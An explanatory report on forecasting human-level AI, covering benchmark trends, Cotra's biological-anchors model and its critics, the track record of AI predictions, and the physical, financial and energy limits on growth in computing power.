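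AI has improved a great deal since then. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this limit at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so its chart can't give a reliable figure for the current limit. A limit of 16 hours also doesn't show that a model could replace an employee for two working days, because the model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

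Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores have risen steadily, but the index compares models with one another, so a high score doesn't mean that a model matches a person.

ARC-AGI-3 does compare models with people, using unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent on another that let it use OpenAI's own tools for managing its working memory. OpenAI described the test as saturated. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds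 of tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed that it is.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Passing a test made of novel puzzles is a lower bar than doing any job a person can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a practical milestone between the two, which is an AI that programs so well that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its mid-2026 update, the group was still forecasting when that would happen.

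Whether the old forecasts were right depends on which hardware human-level AI was supposed to need. If a supercomputer with the brain's computing power should have been enough, human-level AI is at least twenty years late. If it required the $1,000 machine that Moravec expected in the 2020s, the forecast may turn out about right. Kurzweil's date of 2029 could also still prove right. But a correct date would not show that the reasoning behind it was correct. Today's leading models run in data centres, not on $1,000 computers, and engineers built them by training very large networks on text and other data, whereas Kurzweil and Bostrom had both expected the software to come from studying the brain.

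### Running a mind and training one

The forecasters estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind, measured in operations per second. Much of the recent progress has come from increasing training compute, which is a total number of operations. The two are easy to confuse because both involve large powers of ten.

Suppose a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range. In thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, it would perform about 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as twenty brains would perform in thirty years. Blue Gene/L would have taken about 4,600 years to do that many at its 2005 speed, and Summit about five. So a computer fast enough to run a mind can still be far too slow to produce one, at least with present methods.

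Real systems show the same gap between the computing power needed to run a model and to train it. Alexander notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, runs on a computer perhaps ten times as powerful as an average desktop, but that training it on such a computer would have taken tens to hundreds of years. OpenAI instead used a supercomputer for a few months.

The comparison with a human life is very loose. Across Carlsmith's whole range, thirty years of brain activity could be anything from 10^22 to 10^26 operations, so GPT-4's training could equal anywhere from a fifth of such a life to 2,000 of them. The count also starts at birth, so it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the newborn brain.

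### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to repair the old method. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when somebody could afford to train a mind, rather than when a computer could run one. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

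She started with an estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten because she thought AI designs in 2020 were less efficient than nature's. That gave 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model handles as much data as a person does in one second. She then estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network that training sets. Existing networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output, and she thought a model working at human speed would produce between one output every ten seconds and ten a second. Together these figures imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

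Training compute then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α come from measurements of how much more data larger networks need. *H* is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes a second for someone playing a slot machine and may take ten years for someone founding a company. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Because the formula multiplies by *H*, that range alone changes its result by a factor of 10^8 or more.

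She thought short horizons would be enough for much paid work. To answer customer-service calls, for instance, a model could first learn English from the internet, then learn to predict what human agents say in recorded calls, and then improve through customers' ratings. Most of that feedback arrives within minutes. But abilities that evolution refined over whole generations might need a horizon of years.

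Three of her six "anchors" apply the formula with different horizons. A fourth uses the size of the human genome for the number of parameters. The other two count computation in nature directly. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | What training must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
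| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback in up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback in up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback in up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

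Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15 per cent and the long horizon 20 per cent, while Alexander gives the short horizon 20 per cent and the long horizon 15 per cent. Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

She adjusted the lifetime anchor upwards from the 10^24 given by the simple multiplication because engineered things usually perform worse than their natural counterparts. A lower figure would also have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind had already trained to play the video game StarCraft, used enough computing power to be transformative. The evolution anchor multiplies about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 FLOP/s each. It treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because worms are so numerous that the rest hardly affect the total.

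Cotra then estimated when someone could afford enough computing. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world's yearly output. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Her model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 (which she rounded to 2050) and about 78 per cent by 2100.

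Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast earlier. She gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, instead of about 15 per cent by 2036, and her median moved to about 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected, she had come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

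### Yudkowsky's objection

In a December 2021 essay that Alexander summarises, Yudkowsky argued that no version of this method could work. Brains and computers use computation so differently, he said, that matching their totals can't predict when human-level AI will arrive. He made the same point about energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. The energy comparison looks sillier only because people know how brains and chips consume energy, but not how brains, or the first human-level AIs, turn computation into thought.

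In his view, the computing power needed for AI falls as researchers learn more. At some point the falling requirement will meet the rising supply of computing power, but forecasters can plot only the supply.

Cotra's model does include improving algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that it treats improvement as a known method needing less computing power over time, when researchers were likely to replace the method. He tested her rate of improvement on the past. It implied that programmers with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which he thought absurd. He also expected new methods to make AI arrive sooner than she forecast.

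Alexander illustrated the first part of the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The moon travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the growth in ship size to the year when a ship will be as big as the moon, which is 2052 with suitable rounding. Ships were getting bigger, but they could not reach space for reasons other than their size.

### The defence

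Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest reading in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he argued that the method gives an approximate latest date for human-level AI. Once somebody can afford to build it by brute force, somebody will probably do so or find a cheaper way. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. Such a limit holds only if brute force works at all, and he suspected that a language model of the GPT type, trained at the scale Cotra imagined, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. This was the main point of disagreement, because if he was right, the price of the training run didn't matter.

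Other defenders argued that it is right to treat computing power as central. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher quoted by Alexander, pointed out that the computing power available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. He thought researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy asked how this could be right, given that no amount of computing power would let a chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has a range within which more computing power helps, and that new algorithms matter mostly because they extend the range.

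Chess offers some evidence that hardware mattered more and some that algorithms did, depending on the level of play used for the comparison. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. With modern algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have made the winning program more than a thousand times cheaper to run. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level. But algorithms looked far more important for reaching the 2015 level, because the old program could not play that well on any realistic computer.

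### The 2026 look back

In early 2026, Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He concluded that most of its premises had held up but that its predicted date was about twenty years too late. Growth in computing power had driven progress, which had been smooth enough to measure. The change of method Yudkowsky expected had not occurred, and language models had not stalled where he suspected they would.

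The error was in the rate of growth. Alexander relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices. However, she had assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold a year, and it roughly tripled each year.

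Alexander estimated that the model required growth of about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer numbers into researcher Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part she had researched least. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for transformative AI because it seemed harder than recognising images. Alexander reports later evidence that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. But even without her adjustment, the figure would have been much too low, because halving every 16 months is a gain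 of about 1.7-fold a year.

Alexander finds this somewhat encouraging, because a single correction nearly fixes the forecast. But the corrected forecast is still untested. Its date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, and they could be wrong.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method. Averaging estimates removes random errors only if each estimate has some connection with the answer. The computation worms performed has no evident bearing on how engineers will build an AI, and a process that gives it a 10 per cent weight casts doubt on the other anchors. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, leaving the plausible ones in the middle. The reply likens this to trusting an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens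 at the other.

The reply also disputes that the method of building AI stayed the same. Since about 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Some computing has therefore moved from training back to running the models, a change Cotra's formula was not designed to predict. A commenter objected that this matters less than it seems, because long computations soon cost more than hiring a person.

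David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander republished in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific weakness. Cotra had judged how far AI lagged behind the brain by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though AI algorithms would differ enormously between those years. This supports Yudkowsky's main point. The estimate was supposed to reflect what researchers knew in 2020, but most of the evidence behind it was unrelated to that knowledge.

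The brain anchors contributed less to the forecast than their prominence suggests. Alexander observes that removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the predicted date, while changing the growth rate moves it by more than a decade. Later forecasters have looked for a target other than the brain. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons, which measure what existing models can do, to estimate how much effective compute its programming milestone requires.

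### How well do people predict AI?

Hardware forecasts are part of a long series of predictions about AI, most of which involved no calculation. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. A contributor to an online discussion of the paper noticed that the predictors rarely cited each other, with Kurzweil a partial exception, and that many dates seemed to be purely individual guesses.

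In 1988 Moravec predicted a brain-sized supercomputer in 22 years, and in 2001 Kurzweil predicted a brain-sized $1,000 computer, also in 22 years. Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's 2050 forecast by citing the writer Charles Platt's half-joking rule that AI is always thirty years away. The rule fits past predictions only loosely. When the forecaster Matthew Barnett fitted a line through a collection of them, the match was poor. It improved after he left out all dates beyond 2100, a step he called arbitrary, and the median prediction was then 25 years ahead. The popularity of a range of dates is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular calculation is wrong.

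Some also suspect that people predict what they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each colleague's predicted date was about when they would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people date favourable predictions about future technology as late as possible within their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in their much larger collection of predictions and did not find it. Many dates fell well before the end of the predictor's expected life, and many fell well after it.

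In a later study, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions about AI, including those in Kurzweil's 1999 book. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. An explicit model also makes errors easier to find. Cotra wrote down every assumption in her report, so Crox could later identify the one that made her date wrong. Nobody can do this for Bostrom's "wild guess" of fifteen years for the software.

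## Can the growth of computing power continue?

All of these forecasts assume that computing power will keep growing. By most estimates, computers are already powerful enough to run a mind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of Colossus, a supercomputer that the AI company xAI was operating in March 2025, at 2 × 10^20 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If matching one brain takes 10^15 operations a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, Colossus is fast enough to match 200,000 brains.

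Training still requires growth in computing power. The median estimate for Cotra's short-horizon anchor was 10^32 operations, and the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. More computing power and better algorithms would together have to make up the remaining factor of 200,000.

### Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster

For about thirty years chipmakers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why in 1974. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to *C* × *V*². Here *C* is its capacitance, the amount of charge needed to raise it by one volt, and *V* is the supply voltage. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old value and lower the voltage in the same proportion:

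1. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, because 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half.
2. Capacitance falls to 0.7 and *V*² to about a half, so each switch uses 0.35 times as much energy.
3. Each transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. Power per unit of area is 2 × 0.35 × 1.4, or about 1. It has not changed.

The new chip does 2.8 times as much work using the same power. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, is why David House could expect performance to double faster than the number of transistors.

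Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Transistors designed for low voltages leak current even when they are off. When the smallest features on a chip measured a thousandth of a millimetre, leakage used about 0.01 per cent as much power as switching did. At a tenth of that size it used roughly 10 per cent, according to figures collected by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips from silicon transistors.)

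If the voltage stays fixed, each switch in the example uses 0.7 times as much energy instead of 0.35, and power per unit of area doubles with every shrink. Engineers could not remove that much heat, so they stopped raising clock rates. Desktop processors had passed 3 billion clock ticks a second by 2005, while Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, runs at 1.83 billion.

New transistor shapes later cut leakage greatly, but chips still need about 0.7 volts. Energy efficiency has kept improving, but more slowly. The number of operations a computer performs per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and has doubled about every 2.7 years since.

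### More operations per tick

Designers could no longer make each operation much faster, so they made chips do more operations at once. The H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 540,000 per clock tick. This parallelism suits neural networks, because training them mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do many of those multiplications at once. A calculation gains much less if every step depends on the one before.

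Designers also shortened the numbers that chips compute with. The circuit for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many transistors as a 4-bit one. Developers have moved AI training from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. They cannot repeat this for long, because three more halvings would reduce 8 bits to one.

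The third change was specialisation. A general-purpose processor uses many of its transistors to control which operation runs next, whereas an AI chip shares that control circuitry among thousands of arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the multiplication itself requires. Designers might therefore gain up to another factor of ten by specialising further, but the chip would be able to do fewer kinds of work.

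### How much better can chips get?

Chipmakers still give each generation of chips a smaller number, such as "3 nanometres", but these names no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. In the 3-nanometre generation, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. The 2022 edition of the industry's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* projected that this distance would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit into the same area, whereas doubling every two years for those fifteen years would give 180 times as many.

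Ho and colleagues call the roadmap pessimistic because, based on physical arguments, transistors could be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. Chipmakers can also stack transistors in layers or join several pieces of silicon, as Nvidia does with two pieces in its Blackwell chips. But each doubling takes more research effort than the last, and factories cost more with each generation. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's law dead, but Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, did not.

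The energy used per operation also has a lower limit. Carlsmith's upper bound for the brain used the minimum energy for erasing one bit, which is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Real chips need far more, for reasons that Ho and colleagues work through in turn:

1. A transistor must hold its bit reliably despite random heat. This raises the cost of each switch to somewhere between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules.
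2. One operation on 4-bit numbers needs at least 30 switches, and perhaps 3,000 once control circuits are included.
3. Each switch also has to charge a wire. Wires now account for much of a chip's energy use, and their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007.

After accounting for uncertainty in each step, they estimate a limit of about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, which is 200 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate in the mid-2040s.

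Such a chip, running on the brain's 20 watts, would perform about 6 × 10^15 operations a second. That is six times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, but well below 10^17, the top of his range. If the middle estimate is right, physics allows ordinary silicon to become as energy-efficient as a brain.

Kurzweil's later dates are much harder to reconcile with physical limits. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free and reached the efficiency limit, the same $33,000 would buy roughly 2,000 times as much computing at constant electricity prices. Kurzweil's 2001 curve requires a ten-billion-fold increase between 2023 and 2049. Getting past the limit would take a different kind of computer, such as a reversible one, which recovers the energy used in each switching operation instead of losing it as heat.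 Ho and colleagues left reversible computers out of their estimate because chipmakers would have to redesign their devices substantially.

### Where AI's growth comes from

Moore's law accounts for only about a fifth of the recent growth in AI's computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a doubling every two years would give only 1.41-fold a year. The share is calculated from the logarithms of these factors because growth factors multiply. Over six years, Moore's law alone would have multiplied training compute by 8, but the actual increase was about 10,000-fold.

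In a separate analysis, Epoch AI divided the growth since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, into three parts. The shares in the table are calculated from the logarithms of Epoch AI's median estimates.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 33% |

The figure for faster chips happens to equal the rate of Moore's law, but it measures speed, not the number of transistors. Some of the gain in speed came from using fewer bits per number and from specialised designs, so even this row is not due to Moore's law alone.

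According to the LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The data centre OpenAI is using in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, each about eight times as fast. With nearly twenty times as many chips, the newer system would be about 160 times as powerful, whereas Moore's law would have provided a factor of four over those four years.

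Pilz and colleagues found the same pattern in data they collected on about 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. The speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The hardware cost of a leading machine grew 1.9-fold a year, and its power use doubled every year. They estimate their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing machines could change the results somewhat.

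If the cost of these machines had stayed constant, their speed would have grown only about 1.3-fold a year (2.5/1.9), doubling every two and a half years, which is slower than Moore's law.

### Who pays for it

Growth at the present rate therefore depends on companies spending more every year. Five American companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, build most of the large data centres. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports Epoch AI's finding that their capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, and the cash their businesses generate by about 23 per cent. If both trends held, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

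Analysts' consensus estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, up 30 per cent, but capital spending left only $1.2 billion of that, compared with about $26 billion a year earlier.

Companies can spend more than they earn for a while. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, Amazon has sold bonds, and all five companies are still profitable. Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic's plans, listed in its *AI data centers*, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. AI companies' own spending on computing has also risen fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. But once spending exceeds cash flow,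 its growth depends on outside investors who expect AI to earn the money back.

### Electricity, memory and time

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint on larger machines. They projected what the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need if the trends since 2019 continued:

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading machine, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit operations per second) | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
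| AI chips | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

They thought companies could probably find the chips and the money. But nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies might avoid drawing that much power at one site by spreading a single training run over several.

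So far electricity has not slowed the largest sites. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and the largest sites are now close to one gigawatt. At that pace the record would pass nine gigawatts in 2029, ahead of the projection. Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled even faster, every seven months. Announced plans imply slower growth. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to hold the record in January 2028, would have about two and a half times the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in late 2026. The record would then double every ten or eleven months, or faster if someone builds a larger site that is not yet in the data.

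Memory is another bottleneck. An AI chip needs very fast memory next to it, because moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, by the typical figures in Ho and colleagues. Only three companies make most of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory chip. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies said in May 2026 that shortages had given these companies unprecedented power to raise prices. Processor supply is also tight. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more.

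Bigger projects also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands, and four to five years if someone must first build a new chip factory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates from such figures that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors then wait longer to see whether one round of spending has paid off before they commit to the next. By this reasoning, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as its growth rate at the time suggested.

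There is still little evidence for such a slowdown. Epoch AI itself notes that xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual year or two. Epoch AI also sees signs in its chip sales data that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Projections to 2030

Most published analyses find that the growth could continue until about 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that computing power per leading model could keep growing at current rates until about then without reaching fundamental limits on chip production or energy. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars and a thousand times as much computing as the largest models when the report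 was written.

A training run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a single site of one to five gigawatts could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations. Staying on trend would therefore take a larger site than companies were discussing at the time, or several sites working together.

Companies may not do everything that these analyses show is feasible. One source of growth, longer training runs, will probably end soon however much they spend. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but a very long run isn't worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, growth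 would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

OpenAI's plans imply a further slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converts the company's spending forecasts into computing power, which grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Growth in training compute need not slow at the same time, because companies use most of their computing power for other work, such as experiments and serving customers, and could move more of it to training. Epoch AI estimates that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in a company's total computing power begins to slow.

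If spending stopped growing, computing power would increase only as fast as chips became cheaper, which Epoch AI recently estimated at 1.49-fold a year. Over five years, that rate would multiply computing power by 7, compared with about 3,000 at the present growth rate of training compute. If algorithms did not improve, the gap between Grok 4 and Cotra's 10^32 operations would take about eight years to close at the present rate and about thirty with flat spending. Growth would slow to roughly the pace of Moore's law, and a forecast based on the years since 2020 would be decades too early.

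### One S-curve or many?

A longer-running dispute is about whether exponential growth can last at all. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks that anything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit, so he expects an S-curve wherever Kurzweil sees an exponential. Kurzweil expects each S-curve to be followed by a new one. According to Fisher and Severini, he replied to Modis that they disagreed only about how long the levelling off would take.

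Data from the early part of a curve cannot settle this. The usual formula for an S-curve is

*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the date when growth reaches half the ceiling. While *x* is far below *K*, the formula is almost identical to an exponential with growth rate *r*. An exponential that matches the earliest data overshoots the S-curve by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*/*K*):

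| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |

When an S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, an exponential with the same early growth is only about 11 per cent higher. Nobody could detect that gap on a chart of computing power per dollar, because machines built in the same year often differ severalfold. Yet if the S-curve initially doubled every two years, it would reach half its ceiling little more than six years later. Even a forecaster who is sure that the curve is an S cannot read the ceiling from early data, because ceilings a thousand times apart can fit the data about equally well.

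Modis ran into this problem when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption figures in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now around 92 per cent and still rising. He had offered the number as an illustration and warned that later data could change the curve. Still, this should have been an easy case, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent. Nobody knows the ceiling for technology in general, and Fisher and Severini object that fitting an S-curve to technological progress assumes what the curve is supposed to explain.

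The history of chips fits neither man's view completely. Growth continued after Dennard scaling ended, as Kurzweil would expect, because designers found other ways to use transistors. Under his law of accelerating returns, growth should speed up, but the doubling time for energy efficiency has lengthened from 1.5 to 2.7 years. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar was doubling about every year in 2001, while for AI chips doubling now takes 1.7 years. He also expected a new technology to replace integrated circuits by 2019, but today's AI chips are still integrated circuits.

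Modis's argument is strongest for spending, which has a known limit. Kurzweil says rising investment partly drives his law, but investment cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing infrastructure for AI was 1.4 per cent of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom. Six more doublings would bring the share to about 90 per cent, which would take about eight years if spending kept growing by 70 per cent a year and the economy stayed the same size.

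## Does more computing power make a machine more intelligent?

A computer with more computing power than a brain still needs the right software, and the third premise of the argument from Moore's law is that engineers can supply it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines more intelligent than people within thirty years, based "largely" on the steady improvement in hardware. Critics have since used an example from the same essay against such forecasts.

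### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) used this example to object to relying on Moore's law. He wrote that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess", even though silicon is faster than brain tissue and its advantage grows with each generation of chips.

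Walsh expected machines to become more intelligent than people within 30 or 40 years, and he agreed that Moore's law had helped by letting researchers train on more data and finish sooner. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them.

Conversely, a slow machine could still be intelligent. Vinge mentioned the possibility, which he thought far-fetched, of building the equivalent of a human mind on hardware weaker than a brain, where it would have human thoughts but think slowly. He thought it more likely that developing the software would involve many false starts, so the first such minds would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

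The dog example is less convincing when applied to computers. While working on his paper about superintelligence, Bostrom (1997) asked in *Genius dogs*, a message to an online mailing list, whether a human brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. He pointed out that a person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper can act as a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computer program. A person who worked fast enough could therefore carry out a superintelligent program by hand. A dog can't follow written instructions, so speed would not help it do the same. Computers can also run any program, but someone still has to find a superintelligent one.

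### What a faster mind gains

Hutter analyzed the effect of speed by separating an agent from its environment. If both run twice as fast, they behave exactly as before, only sooner. People in a simulated world would be no cleverer if their computer became faster, and they would not notice the change unless they could see outside, where everything would appear to slow down.

| What runs faster | What the agent gains | What then holds it back |
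|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment | Nothing, unless an outside clock matters | The same limits as before |
| Environment only | More information for each decision | Too little time to process it |
| Agent only | More thought about each observation | Too little new information |

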